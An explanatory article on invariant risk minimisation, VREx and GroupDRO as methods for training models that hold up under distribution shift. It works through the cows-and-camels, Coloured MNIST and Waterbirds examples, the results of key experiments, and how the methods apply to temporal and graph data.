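# Invariant risk minimisation, VREx and GroupDRO on temporal and graph data

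## Distribution shift, environments, and data with time or graph structure

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), variance risk extrapolation (VREx) and group distributionally robust optimisation (GroupDRO) are methods of training a machine-learning model to stay accurate on data unlike the data it learned from. Each is a training objective, a quantity that the training algorithm minimises by adjusting the model. Ordinary training minimises the average error over all the examples, regardless of where they came from. These three objectives require training data divided into parts, such as hospitals, years or families of molecules, and use the differences between the parts as a guide to which patterns will last. Researchers proposed the methods in 2019 and 2020, first tried them mostly on images, text and simulated data, and have since applied them to data ordered by time and to graphs, which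 are networks of linked items such as papers that cite one another.

Invariant risk minimisation, VREx and GroupDRO all address distribution shift. Data are in-distribution (ID) for a model if they come from the same process as its training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if they come from a different one. Arjovsky's doctoral thesis, *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (2021), gives the example of a translation program trained on United Nations documents. New UN documents are ID, but requests from the public are OOD because people write more colloquially and use words with different frequencies.

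### Cows, camels and environments

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky et al., 2019), the paper that introduced IRM, describes a thought experiment in which a neural network learns to tell cows from camels in photographs. Most of the cows stand in green pasture and most of the camels in desert. The network does well in training but fails on easy pictures of cows on a sandy beach, because it has learned to label green landscapes "cow" and beige ones "camel".

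Now suppose that the photographs come from two countries. In one, 80% of the cows stand on grass, and in the other 90%. (Arjovsky's thesis suggests Britain and Goa, where more of the cows go to the beach.) Each country is an *environment*, meaning a part of the data collected under one set of conditions. Many researchers say "domain" for the same thing, and those who work on GroupDRO say "group". The *loss* of a model on one example measures how far its prediction lies from the true label, and the *risk* of a model f in environment e is its average loss there:

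Rᵉ(f) = E[ℓ(f(Xᵉ), Yᵉ)]

Here Xᵉ is an input from environment e, Yᵉ is its label, ℓ is the loss function and E is the average over all the data that environment could produce. *Empirical risk minimisation* (ERM) is ordinary training, which pools the examples from every environment and picks the model with the lowest average loss.

An example with invented numbers shows how ERM can go wrong. Each mistake has a loss of 1, and only the cows are counted. The rule "green means cow" misclassifies 20% of the cows in the first country and 10% in the second, so it averages 15% with equal numbers from each. A rule based on body shape, learned from too few pictures, misclassifies 22% of the cows on any background. ERM selects the background rule because its average loss is lower. On photographs taken entirely on beaches, the background rule gets every cow wrong, while the shape rule still misclassifies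 22%.

The green background is a *spurious feature*, one whose link with the label varies between environments. Body shape is an *invariant feature*, one whose link with the label is the same in all of them. The gap between 80% and 90% is the only clue that separates the two, and pooling and shuffling the photographs destroys it. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that this shuffling is common practice. For example, the NIST collection of handwritten digits came from different writers under different conditions, and the makers of MNIST, the popular dataset derived from it, mixed the writers so that the training and test sets would resemble each other.

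The example is a little unfair to ERM, as Arjovsky concedes in the thesis. Shape identifies a cow perfectly and grass does not, so with unlimited and varied photographs ERM alone would learn to rely on shape, even in a single country. The failure depends on limited data, and it is worst in networks with more parameters than training examples. In other problems, though, the spurious feature predicts the label better than the invariant one in every training environment, and more data of the same kind do not help.

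The choice of environments matters too. Two random halves of a dataset follow the same distribution, so comparing them reveals nothing. Splitting the data on an arbitrary variable produces differences, but Arjovsky and colleagues warn that it can also create new spurious links and destroy the invariant one.

### Covariate shift and concept shift

The joint distribution of inputs X and labels Y has two factors, P(X, Y) = P(X) P(Y|X). The factor P(X) describes how often each input turns up, and P(Y|X) describes how probable each label is once the input is known. In *covariate shift* only the inputs change:

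P_train(X) ≠ P_test(X), while P_train(Y|X) = P_test(Y|X)

In *concept shift* the relation of label to input changes:

P_train(Y|X) ≠ P_test(Y|X)

*Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, gives everyday examples of covariate shift and concept shift. Covariate shift occurs when a classifier trained on photographs of cats and dogs is applied to cartoons, since a drawn cat looks different but is still a cat. American names for soft drinks show concept shift, because the same drink has different names in different regions.

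Covariate shift and concept shift often occur together. Krueger and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, which introduced VREx, assume that both can occur at once. Gui, Li and colleagues (2022), in *GOOD*, a benchmark for graph learning under shift, found that they could not create pure concept shift. They created concept shift by correlating an irrelevant feature, such as colour, with the label. This also correlated the feature with whatever determines the label, so P(X) changed too.

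Whether the cow on the beach is an example of covariate shift or concept shift depends on what counts as X. If X is the whole photograph, the shift is covariate, because a cow on sand is still a cow. If X is only the background colour, the shift is concept shift, because P(Y|X) changes: beige went with camels in training but goes with cows on the beach. The choice of X matters because a neural network classifies from an internal representation of its input, and researchers apply both terms to representations as well as to raw inputs, as Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) note in *A Survey of Deep Graph Learning under Distribution Shifts*. The same photographs can therefore involve covariate shift for a network that has kept the animal's shape and concept shift for one that has kept only the scenery.

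### The worst of all environments

The goal that the three objectives broadly share is low risk in the worst environment that the model could meet. In symbols, they aim for a model f that makes

R_OOD(f) = max Rᵉ(f), over all possible environments e

as small as possible, although the training data cover only a few of those environments. With the invented numbers above, and beaches among the possible environments, this quantity is 100% for the background rule and 22% for the shape rule.

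Arjovsky has two practical objections to minimising the average error across environments instead of the maximum. The average requires a probability for every environment, which prior knowledge seldom supplies in usable form, and even with those probabilities the calculation would often be intractable. He also admits that the maximum has a defect. A noisier environment can dominate it, so it fails to distinguish two models that have the same error there, even if one is worse in the easier environments. He thinks ERM is essentially the best anyone can do if future environments are drawn at random from the same source as the training ones, only the average matters, and nothing else is known about the problem.

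The objectives also cover sets of environments of different sizes. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, the main paper on GroupDRO, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) take the maximum risk only over the groups in the training data and their mixtures. In the cow example, this criterion still favours the background rule, because its error rate in its worst country is 20%, against 22% for the shape rule. Krueger and colleagues designed VREx to cover environments beyond these mixtures by penalising differences in risk between environments. IRM aims to cover the same wider set by learning a representation on which one classifier is optimal in every environment.

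The goal is out of reach if environments can differ in any way at all. Dive into Deep Learning illustrates this with a world in which all cats become dogs overnight and vice versa. The pictures stay the same, so nothing in them reveals the change, and a classifier that was right before is now wrong about every picture. Any method therefore has to assume something about how environments differ, and Arjovsky describes his subject as a "quest for assumptions". A useful assumption must be weak enough to hold for real data but strong enough to improve results.

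IRM and VREx assume that some part of the input keeps the same relationship with the label in every environment, and that the training environments differ from one another in the same ways as future environments will differ from them, though perhaps by less. *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ahuja et al., 2021) shows that even when the invariant features contain all the information about the label, OOD generalisation in linear classification is impossible unless the values those features take in training and test overlap.

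### Data ordered by time

When data have dates, the natural test is to train a model on the past and use it to predict the future. *Wild-Time* (Yao, Choi and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark of such problems, describes a model that estimated flu cases from internet searches. It worked remarkably well in 2008 but predicted double the true incidence in 2013. *Wild-Time* also gives an example of concept shift, where the correct label for the same input changes. The phrase "neural network attack" in the title of a scientific paper once indicated computer security, but it later became more common in machine learning.

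Unlike the two countries in the cow example, years have an order. If change is gradual, the past may contain a trend that a model could in principle continue. Not all change over time is a trend, however. Dive into Deep Learning mentions a recommendation system that keeps suggesting Santa hats long after Christmas. Optimising for the worst case is also less suitable here, since a forecaster usually cares about the next few years rather than every conceivable one.

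A date is also not the same as an environment. Yao and colleagues stress that the distribution may not change between one timestamp and the next, and that a data stream arrives without marked boundaries. Using IRM or GroupDRO on a stream therefore requires first deciding where each environment starts and ends. They treated windows of consecutive timestamps as environments.

### Graphs and message passing

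A graph consists of *nodes* and the *edges* that link them. In a molecule, the nodes are atoms and the edges are chemical bonds; in a citation network, the nodes are papers and the edges are citations. A model's input therefore includes both the features of the nodes and the pattern of edges. Wu, Yan and colleagues (2022), in *Handling Distribution Shifts on Graphs*, point out that graphs differ from images or text because linked nodes are not independent examples, even within a single environment, and because the edges themselves carry information about the labels.

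Most models for such data are graph neural networks (GNNs), which work by *message passing*. In the formulation of *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry* (2017), each node sums the messages from its neighbours in every round and uses the total to update its own representation, with learned functions. For example, suppose three papers are linked in a row, A–B–C, with features 1, 2 and 6, and each paper replaces its number with the average of its own and its neighbours' numbers. After one round, A has 1.5, B has 3 and C has 4. After a second round, A has 2.25, which depends on C's original feature even though no edge joins A and C.

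If we add an edge between A and C and start again, A has 3 after one round instead of 1.5, although no feature has changed. A shift in the connections alone can alter what a GNN computes for every node nearby. Zhang and colleagues accordingly divide covariate shift on graphs into shifts of features, structure and size. They divide concept shift similarly, as either the features or the connections can change their relation to the label. According to the survey *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026), distribution shift came up under different names in nearly every field of application it covers.

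Tasks on graphs also differ in what counts as one example. In a *graph-level* task the model predicts a label for a whole graph. One dataset in GOOD, for instance, consists of molecules, and the task is to predict whether each one inhibits the replication of HIV. The molecules are separate from one another, and researchers can sort them into environments by size or by scaffold, the structural core of the molecule. In a *node-level* task the model predicts a label for each node, such as the subject area of each paper in a citation network, and very often the whole dataset is a single graph. (Link prediction, where the model has to say whether an edge exists, is a third type.)

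Methods that rely on environments are awkward to apply at the node level. Wu and colleagues treat each node and its surroundings, up to a fixed number of links away, as one example, but these neighbourhoods overlap. An environment can still mean where or when the nodes arose. *Graph Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Causal Intervention* (2024) gives the examples of a social network collected at a university or from LinkedIn, and of proteins from different species. But a single graph often comes with no record of which node belongs to which environment. All the data then count as one environment, so the three objectives have no environments to compare. *CGRL* (2026) still describes environment labels for nodes as often unavailable or hard to define.

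In a *dynamic graph*, the nodes, edges or features change over time, so it has the difficulties of both temporal and graph data. Wu and colleagues note that in a payment network, for example, the flow of money and the pattern of illicit transactions both depend on the period and the state of the market.

### Four views of the objectives

Researchers disagree about what IRM, VREx and GroupDRO achieve on data like these. Proponents argue that, given suitable environments, these objectives steer a model away from spurious features that ERM would rely on. Sceptics argue that ERM does as well when done carefully. Others think graphs need their own methods. *Dissecting the Failure of Invariant Learning on Graphs* (2024) supports this view by proving, for a simple model of the data, that IRM and VREx can learn spurious features in a graph even though they can learn the invariant ones when the links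 are absent. Still others argue for modelling drift over time directly because, as Yao and colleagues suggest, a model given the dates could learn past trends and extrapolate them.

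## The case for invariance: how IRM works and when it succeeds

IRM splits a model into a *representation* Φ, which turns each input into features, and a classifier w, which turns those features into a prediction, so the whole model is w∘Φ. Arjovsky and colleagues look for a representation for which the same classifier is the best in every training environment. In the cow example, a Φ that keeps only the animal's shape meets this requirement, but one that keeps only the background does not, because the best classifier would give green grass more weight in one country than in the other.

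A regression problem in the same paper puts numbers on this. The feature X₁ is a cause of the label Y, and X₂ is an effect of it:

X₁ = noise with variance σ²

Y = X₁ + noise with variance σ²

X₂ = Y + noise with variance 1

In one environment σ² is 10 and in the other it is 20. Least-squares regression on X₁ alone gives a coefficient of 1 in both. Regression on X₂ alone gives 0.952 in the first environment and 0.976 in the second. With both features, the weight on X₁ is 0.091 in the first and 0.048 in the second. Only the rule that uses X₁ alone stays the same across environments, but it is the least accurate in training. Its mean squared error is 10 in the first environment and 20 in the second, while the rules that use X₂ have errors below 1. ERM therefore relies mostly on X₂, and its error can grow without limit in an environment where something disturbs X₂.

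The invariant rule is also the causal one. This reflects IRM's origin in invariant causal prediction, a method that Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen published in 2016. Their method searches for a subset of the input variables whose regression errors have the same distribution in every environment, and treats that subset as the causes of the label. The search grows exponentially with the number of variables, and it makes little sense for photographs, where individual pixels don't cause the label. The method also fails on the example above, because the noise in Y differs between the environments. IRM keeps the principle of invariance but learns features instead of choosing among given variables.

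### From a nested problem to IRMv1

Written out, IRM is a constrained optimisation problem. Choose Φ and w to minimise

Σₑ Rᵉ(w∘Φ)

subject to: w minimises Rᵉ(w̄∘Φ) over all classifiers w̄, for every training environment e

Minimising the sum favours accurate prediction, as in ERM, while the constraint enforces invariance. For squared error and cross-entropy, invariance means that the average label given the features, E[Yᵉ | Φ(Xᵉ) = h], is the same in any two environments for every feature value h that occurs in both.

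The problem is hard to solve because each constraint contains its own optimisation. To check a candidate Φ, the algorithm would have to find the best classifier on top of it in each environment, then do so again after every small change to Φ. Bae, Choi and Lee (2021), in *Meta-Learned Invariant Risk Minimization*, address this nested problem fairly directly. Their algorithm adapts the model to one environment with a gradient step, measures the adapted model's risk in the other environments, and adjusts the original parameters to reduce that risk. Arjovsky and colleagues instead simplified the problem into IRMv1, which ordinary gradient descent can handle.

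They begin by replacing the constraint with a penalty. The model may now violate invariance, at a price:

Σₑ [ Rᵉ(w∘Φ) + λ · D(w, Φ, e) ]

Here D measures how far w is from optimal in environment e, and the penalty weight λ sets how much invariance matters relative to accuracy.

The squared distance between w and the best classifier for environment e is an obvious choice for D, but it jumps at the solution that the algorithm is supposed to find, so gradient descent cannot approach that solution gradually. Suppose that Φ in the regression example keeps X₁ and multiplies X₂ by a number c. At c = 0, the representation drops X₂ and is invariant. At c = 0.001, the best classifier undoes the shrinkage by giving the second feature a weight of about 900, so it lies very far from the invariant classifier.

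Arjovsky and colleagues therefore measure something smoother. A linear classifier with squared error is optimal when it satisfies the normal equations, the conditions under which the slope of the risk is zero. Their penalty is the size of the violation:

D(w, Φ, e) = ‖ E[Φ(Xᵉ)Φ(Xᵉ)ᵀ] w − E[Φ(Xᵉ)Yᵉ] ‖²

This quantity changes smoothly with Φ and w, and it is zero only if w is optimal in environment e.

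The model can still reduce the penalty by rescaling alone. If Φ shrinks to a tenth of its size and w grows tenfold, every prediction stays the same, but the penalty falls to a hundredth of its value. Fixing w prevents this without limiting the predictions the model can make, since Φ can absorb any change that w would have made. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that for linear models w can be a single number, so they set it to 1.0 and let Φ output the prediction itself.

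In this form the penalty is, up to a constant, the squared derivative of the risk with respect to w. That derivative exists for other losses too, which gives the general objective:

IRMv1: minimise over Φ Σₑ [ Rᵉ(Φ) + λ · ‖∇_w Rᵉ(w·Φ)‖² at w = 1.0 ]

The fixed classifier multiplies every prediction by 1. The gradient of the risk in environment e with respect to this multiplier shows whether scaling the predictions there slightly up or down would lower the risk. If the loss is convex, a gradient of zero means that no rescaling would help. A model that is underconfident in one environment and overconfident in another is penalised in both. Setting λ = 0 removes the penalty and reduces the objective to ERM.

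Training estimates the gradient in IRM's penalty from small random batches of examples, and squaring this noisy estimate would inflate the penalty on average. To remove this bias, Arjovsky and colleagues multiply the gradients from two separate batches of the same environment.

The simplifications can give the penalised problem several separate solutions, so the result may depend on where training starts. A model that always outputs zero also has zero penalty, and only the risk term rules it out.

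### Coloured MNIST in two bits

The standard demonstration of IRM is Coloured MNIST, in which handwritten digits are coloured red or green. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) reduces it to a problem small enough to solve by hand. The label Y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The digit signal X₁ differs from Y 25% of the time in both training environments. The colour signal X₂ predicts Y better than X₁ in both, but its error rate varies, from 10% in one environment to 20% in the other.

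ERM pools the two environments and uses both signals, while IRM uses the digit alone:

| Digit signal | Colour signal | ERM prediction | IRM prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 0.889 | 0.5 |
| +1 | −1 | −0.308 | 0.5 |
| −1 | +1 | 0.308 | −0.5 |
| −1 | −1 | −0.889 | −0.5 |

The sign of the ERM prediction always follows the colour. Kamath and colleagues measure loss as half the squared error, which gives ERM losses of about 0.17 and 0.27 in the two training environments and IRM a loss of 0.375 in both. If the colour link flips so that colour is wrong 90% of the time, ERM's loss rises to 0.985, which is worse than the 0.5 from always predicting zero, while IRM's loss stays at 0.375.

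An example shows how the IRMv1 penalty detects the colour. The best colour-only rule for the pooled data is "predict 0.7 times the colour signal", but the best multiple is 0.8 in the first environment and 0.6 in the second. The gradient with respect to the dummy classifier is therefore −0.07 in the first, where larger predictions would reduce the loss, and +0.07 in the second, where smaller ones would. The penalty is the sum of the squared gradients, 0.0098. For the rule "predict 0.5 times the digit signal", both gradients are zero, so the penalty is also zero.

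The colour rule has a total loss of 0.51 over the two environments, compared with 0.75 for the digit rule. Adding the penalty with λ = 1 barely changes these totals, and the colour rule's is still lower. With λ = 10,000, the colour rule's total rises to about 98.5, while the digit rule's stays at 0.75.

In practice, researchers raise λ during training. Choe, Ham and Park (2020), in *An Empirical Study of Invariant Risk Minimization*, kept it at 1 for the first 100 of 500 steps and then set it to 10,000. Ahuja, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?*, used a weight of between 10,000 and 100,000 after step 190. They probably delayed the increase because the penalty is already almost zero for an untrained network whose outputs are close to zero, and a large λ from the start would tend to keep the network near this zero solution.

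In the two-bit problem, Kamath and colleagues confirm that replacing the full constraint with the condition of a zero gradient leads to the same digit-only predictor. (With a more reliable digit signal, the simplified version can choose a worse predictor than ERM.)

### The original experiment

Arjovsky and colleagues ran the experiment on real images of digits. They labelled the digits 0 to 4 as one class and 5 to 9 as the other, then flipped each label with probability 25%. They coloured each image to match the resulting label, but used the wrong colour in 20% of cases in one training environment, 10% in the other and 90% in the test environment. Because of the label noise, a model that recognises every digit perfectly and ignores colour is right only 75% of the time.

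| Method | Accuracy in training environments | Accuracy in test environment |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on greyscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible without colour | 75% | 75% |

IRM lost almost 17 points of training accuracy but gained almost 50 points in the test environment. Its test accuracy was within about six points of that of a network trained without the colours.

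The size of this gain depends partly on how the experimenters chose the settings. Kamath and colleagues point out that Arjovsky's team picked the IRM network from many random configurations by its accuracy in all three environments, including the test environment, which nobody can do when the test environment is new. When they compared the whole range of random configurations, using squared error, IRMv1 still clearly beat ERM. But the IRMv1 network that did best on the training objective did worse in the test environment than always predicting zero. The experiment is therefore good evidence that IRMv1 can find the invariant solution, but much weaker evidence that a user would know when it had.

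The effect carries over to text. Choe and colleagues took sentences from film reviews, labelled as positive or negative, and ended each with a full stop or an exclamation mark, chosen so that the punctuation usually matched the label. When the link was reversed, ERM's accuracy was 30.4% and IRMv1's was 61.4%, almost the same as that of a model trained on unaltered sentences (61.5%). They too used the test environment to choose the settings.

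### Environments that differ enough

The differences between environments have to be large enough to measure. Choe and colleagues varied the gap between the colour error rates of the two training environments while keeping their average at 20%. With no gap, no algorithm could distinguish colour from shape. IRMv1 beat ERM with any gap, did better than chance once the gap reached five percentage points, and approached the greyscale model's accuracy (70.6%) as the gap widened.

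IRMv1 can succeed even when the feature it should rely on is not perfectly invariant. In another experiment, Choe and colleagues let the label noise differ between the environments, so that how well shape predicted the label also varied. A gap of five points in the label noise did no harm, with a test accuracy of 70.4%. At a gap of ten points, shape varied as much as colour did and accuracy fell to about 50%. At larger gaps, the model came to rely on colour. This suggests that IRMv1 relies on whichever feature varies less. That is reassuring for real data, where exact invariance must be rare, but it also means that IRMv1 will discard the feature a researcher hopes to keep if that feature is the less stable one in the training data.

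IRM's advantage over ERM also depends on how strongly the invariant and spurious features predict the label. When Choe and colleagues removed the label noise, shape predicted the label perfectly, so using the colours could do little to improve ERM's predictions. ERM reached 92.7% in the test environment and IRMv1 91.0%, even with twenty times the usual number of training steps. Guo, Zhang and colleagues, in *Out-of-distribution Prediction with Invariant Risk Minimization*, find that IRM's performance can also drop dramatically when the spurious feature predicts the label very strongly. The conditions that favour IRM lie between these cases, where the spurious feature is predictive enough to mislead ERM but still varies visibly across environments.

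IRMv1 also does worse with more classes. In the study by Choe and colleagues, its accuracy was 67.6% with two classes, 62.0% with five and 58.6% with ten, while the greyscale model stayed near 72%. IRMv1 was still well ahead of ERM, which reached 41.0% with five classes and 39.2% with ten.

### How many environments

Two environments suffice for Coloured MNIST, but a general guarantee asks for more. Arjovsky and colleagues prove one for linear models. They assume that the label depends linearly on some hidden invariant variables plus independent noise ε, and that the d observed inputs are a linear mixture of those variables and spurious ones. Let r be the rank of Φ, meaning the number of independent directions of the input that it keeps. If there are more than

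d − r + d/r

training environments, and they are in *linear general position*, then a predictor that is invariant across the training environments is invariant across all possible ones. General position means that for every non-zero vector x, the vectors E[XᵉXᵉᵀ]x − E[Xᵉεᵉ], one for each environment, span more than d − r dimensions. Roughly speaking, each environment has to rule out some spurious solution that the others leave open. Almost any set of environments with different input covariances satisfies this, so the real demand is their number. With ten inputs, a representation of rank 1 needs 20 environments and one of rank 5 needs eight.

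Most real datasets would fall short of those numbers, since they may have thousands of inputs but only a handful of environments. Arjovsky and colleagues call the theorem pessimistic because two environments were often enough in their experiments, but they could not prove a version for nonlinear models. Ahuja and colleagues extend the guarantee to polynomial models, where the required number of environments grows even faster, as the number of inputs raised to the degree of the polynomial.

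Kamath and colleagues show that almost any two environments can be enough to determine all the representations that are invariant in the full sense of IRM. This holds when inputs and labels have finitely many possible values and a single analytic formula generates every environment from a few parameters, such as the colour error rate in the two-bit problem. An analytic formula is one that a power series can express, so its behaviour in one region fixes its behaviour everywhere. If the formula is merely continuous, even infinitely many training environments may not be enough, because the pattern can change outside the range they cover. Nobody can tell from a real dataset which case applies, so the number of environments that IRM needs in practice remains an empirical question.

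### Overlap, and environments where the shortcut fails

The invariance condition compares the average label at feature values that occur in more than one environment. If no value does, the condition holds for any representation because there is nothing to compare. Ahuja and colleagues give the example of bird photographs in one environment and bird sketches in another. If even the ideal representation places the two in different regions, IRM cannot be expected to help. They suspect that disagreement between ERM models trained separately on each environment is a useful warning sign. If the environments overlap strongly and the models make very different predictions, the models are probably exploiting spurious features.

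Finding the invariant predictor is also useful only if it is the predictor we want. Koyama and Yamaguchi (2020), in *When can we formulate the Out-of-Distribution Generalization problem as an invariance problem?*, give a condition under which an invariant predictor has the lowest worst-case risk, including for nonlinear models. For every possible environment, there must be a modified version, also possible, in which the input contains no information about the label beyond what the invariant features provide. Their example is a dog photographed on grass. A photographer could recreate the light and wind in a studio and photograph the same dog against a green screen, so that the background contains no information about the animal. If such pictures can occur, a model should ignore backgrounds. But if the model will only ever see animals in their natural habitats, the background is always informative,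 and ignoring it makes the model less accurate than it could be.

### Which shifts favour IRM

Even with overlap and variety, IRM has no advantage over ERM if both find the same solution. Ahuja and colleagues prove that this happens under covariate shift, where P(Y|X) is the same in every environment. With enough data, both methods converge on the ideal predictor, and for large classes of models they need nearly the same number of examples.

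ERM and IRM behave differently when the input includes a feature that is an effect of the label, which Ahuja and colleagues call *anti-causal*, or one that shares a hidden cause, or *confounder*, with the label. For linear and polynomial models of such data, ERM converges to a predictor that uses the spurious feature, however many examples it has, while IRM converges to the ideal predictor. Under the assumptions of the linear theorem, IRM needs about four times as many examples to halve its squared distance from the ideal predictor.

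To test the theory, Ahuja and colleagues built four versions of Coloured MNIST that differ in why colour and label go together. In the covariate-shift version they kept images more often when the colour matched the digit class, without adding label noise, so shape still determined the label. In the confounded version, the random event that corrupts the label also influences the colour. The anti-causal version is the original, and the last version mixes the two. These are the test errors in per cent, with the smallest and the largest training sets:

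| Source of the colour link | ERM, 1,000 images | IRM, 1,000 images | ERM, 60,000 images | IRM, 60,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection (covariate shift) | 47.3 | 42.8 | 8.2 | 9.6 |
| Confounder | 65.2 | 65.6 | 67.6 | 44.9 |
| Anti-causal | 78.0 | 77.1 | 72.0 | 32.8 |
| Confounder and anti-causal | 65.4 | 67.0 | 59.7 | 32.8 |

The pattern fits the theory. More data solves ERM's problem under covariate shift but barely helps it in the other three cases. IRM also needs enough data. With 1,000 images it did no better than ERM in those three cases, and clear gains appeared only from 10,000. Even with 60,000 images, its error in the confounded version was little better than guessing.

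Ahuja and colleagues chose the penalty weight by performance on held-out data from the training environments, which addresses part of the objection to the original experiment. But the smallest weight they allowed was 10,000, so validation could not have selected a weight near zero, which would have amounted to ERM.

Even when there is a spurious feature, IRM's advantage over ERM can disappear as the sample grows. In a regression experiment with a confounder, IRM was much closer to the true coefficients with 50 examples (an error of 0.59, against 1.48 for ERM), but with 2,000 examples both methods had an error of 0.07. ERM was biased in theory, but the bias was too small to matter here.

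IRM may have little to add in much of machine learning. When people label photographs, they base the label on the picture, and different annotators apply much the same rule, so P(Y|X) hardly varies. Ahuja and colleagues offer this as one explanation for why IRM did not outperform ERM in a 2020 comparison by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz. *Towards Understanding Variants of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2024) notes that later versions of IRM do not consistently surpass well-tuned ERM either. Arjovsky and colleagues expect invariance to be more useful where the label comes from something other than the input, as when a model predicts the result of a tumour biopsy from an X-ray of the same patient.

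## The case for controlling risk in each environment: GroupDRO and VREx

GroupDRO and VREx use less information than IRM. IRM's penalty depends on how the loss in each environment would respond if the predictions were scaled up or down. GroupDRO and VREx use only the list of risks, one number per environment:

R₁(f), R₂(f), …, R_m(f)

ERM averages the risks across environments, weighting each environment by its share of the data. GroupDRO takes the largest risk, and VREx adds a penalty for their spread. Both methods assume that a model relying on a feature whose link with the label varies will usually do better in some environments than in others, so the problem should show up in the risks.

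### Minimising the worst risk

GroupDRO chooses the model f that solves

min over f of [ max over training groups g of R_g(f) ]

Sagawa and colleagues start from the aim of low risk on any mixture of the groups. This is equivalent to low risk on the worst group, because the risk on a mixture is a weighted average of the group risks and can't exceed the largest of them. If a diagnostic model errs on at most 12% of patients in each of two hospitals, it errs on at most 12% in any mixture of those patients. This guarantee doesn't extend to a third hospital whose patients are unlike both.

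In *Maximum Risk Minimization with Random Forests*, Freni, Fries and colleagues (2025) show that if the inputs have the same distribution in every environment and the noise is constant, the guarantee for squared error also covers new environments where the average label for each input is a weighted average of the training environments' values.

They also address Arjovsky's worry that a noisy environment can dominate the maximum. They minimise the largest *regret* instead of the largest risk, where regret is the model's risk in an environment minus the lowest risk any available model could reach there. With squared error and a rich enough class of models, this subtracts exactly the noise in each environment.

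The worst group can change from one training step to the next, which makes the maximum awkward to minimise directly. Sagawa and colleagues instead keep a weight q_g for each group and alternate two updates. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, write the update of the weights as

q_g ← q_g · exp(η R_g(f)), then divide every weight by the sum of the weights

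where η sets how fast the weights move. The other update is an ordinary gradient step on the weighted loss Σ q_g R_g(f). Suppose two groups start with weights of 0.5 and have risks of 0.2 and 1.0. With η = 1, one update changes the weights to 0.31 and 0.69, and a second, if the risks stayed the same, to 0.17 and 0.83. The model then improves mainly on the second group until the risks draw level.

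Sagawa and colleagues found that an older algorithm, which put all the weight on the worst group at each iteration, was unstable in some settings. For convex losses, they prove that the expected gap between their own algorithm's worst-case risk and the best possible one shrinks at least as fast as 1/√T over T steps. Its running time differs from ERM's by less than 5%.

### Groups built around a known shortcut

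Sagawa and colleagues tested GroupDRO on three datasets, with one group for each combination of label and suspected spurious attribute. Waterbirds consists of bird photographs pasted onto backgrounds of land or water, and only 56 of its 4,795 training images show waterbirds on land. In CelebA, a set of celebrity faces, the label is hair colour and the attribute is gender. Blond men make up 1,387 of the 162,770 examples. MultiNLI contains pairs of sentences, and the model must decide whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Contradictions often contain words such as "never", so the rare group is pairs in which the second sentence contains a negation but follows from the first (1,521 of 206,175).

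A rule that uses only the background misclassifies every waterbird on land, so its risk in that group is 100% and GroupDRO will reject it. But whoever defined these groups already knew that the background was the spurious feature. Groups defined only by where or when the data were collected, such as hospitals or years, seldom isolate a shortcut's failures so cleanly.

### Networks that fit every group

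Even with ideal groups, GroupDRO did little at first on two of the three datasets. These are the test accuracies in the worst group, in per cent, under three training regimes:

| Dataset | Regularisation | ERM | GroupDRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Standard | 60.0 | 76.9 |
| CelebA | Standard | 41.1 | 41.1 |
| MultiNLI | Standard | 65.7 | 66.4 |
| Waterbirds | Strong weight penalty | 21.3 | 84.6 |
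| CelebA | Strong weight penalty | 37.8 | 86.7 |
| Waterbirds | Early stopping | 6.7 | 86.0 |
| CelebA | Early stopping | 25.0 | 88.3 |
| MultiNLI | Early stopping | 66.0 | 77.7 |

Under the standard regime, the networks fitted at least 99% of the training examples in every group, whichever objective they were trained with. A network with far more parameters than examples can memorise the 56 waterbirds on land individually and use the background to classify everything else. Its training risk is then close to zero in every group, including the worst one, so GroupDRO has almost nothing left to reduce, even though the network can still misclassify new waterbirds on land.

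Zhai and colleagues prove a stronger result for any method that trains on weighted losses. They first consider a linear model with more parameters than training examples, trained on squared error. Each gradient step adds a combination of the training inputs to the parameters, and the weights affect only how much of each input it adds. If the inputs are linearly independent, exactly one of the points these steps can reach fits every example perfectly. Training that drives the error to zero must therefore end at that point whatever the weights were, and so does ERM. They extend the result to very wide neural networks, assuming that each example's weight settles at a value above zero. The theorem only describes where training ends up if it continues indefinitely, which may be why GroupDRO kept a lead on Waterbirds under the standard regime.

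The remedy is to stop the network from fitting every training example. Sagawa and colleagues raised the penalty on large parameters (weight decay) from its usual 0.0001 to 1.0 for Waterbirds and 0.1 for CelebA, or ended training after a few passes through the data. A model that can't fit every example must lose accuracy on some of them. With ERM, accuracy drops in the rare group, which has little effect on the average, while GroupDRO protects that group. The regularisation must be strong, since Zhai and colleagues prove that the result differs from ERM's only if the penalty significantly lowers training performance. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) also recommends strong weight decay and early stopping.

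Small groups still generalise worse than large ones. In the regularised Waterbirds model, accuracy fell by 15.4 points between training and test in the smallest group and by 1.0 point in the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore add C/√n_g to each group's risk, where n_g is the number of examples in the group and C is a tuned constant. With C = 2, the best value in validation, this adds 0.27 to the risk for the 56 waterbirds on land. The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5% but lowered average accuracy by about three points.

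The table above flatters GroupDRO somewhat, because strong regularisation makes ERM worse in the rare groups. A fairer comparison gives each method its own best settings. It should also include *upweighting*, which simply samples every group equally often. Worst-group test accuracies were then:

| Dataset | ERM | Upweighting | GroupDRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7 | 88.0 | 91.4 |
| CelebA | 47.8 | 83.3 | 88.9 |
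| MultiNLI | 66.4 | 64.8 | 77.7 |

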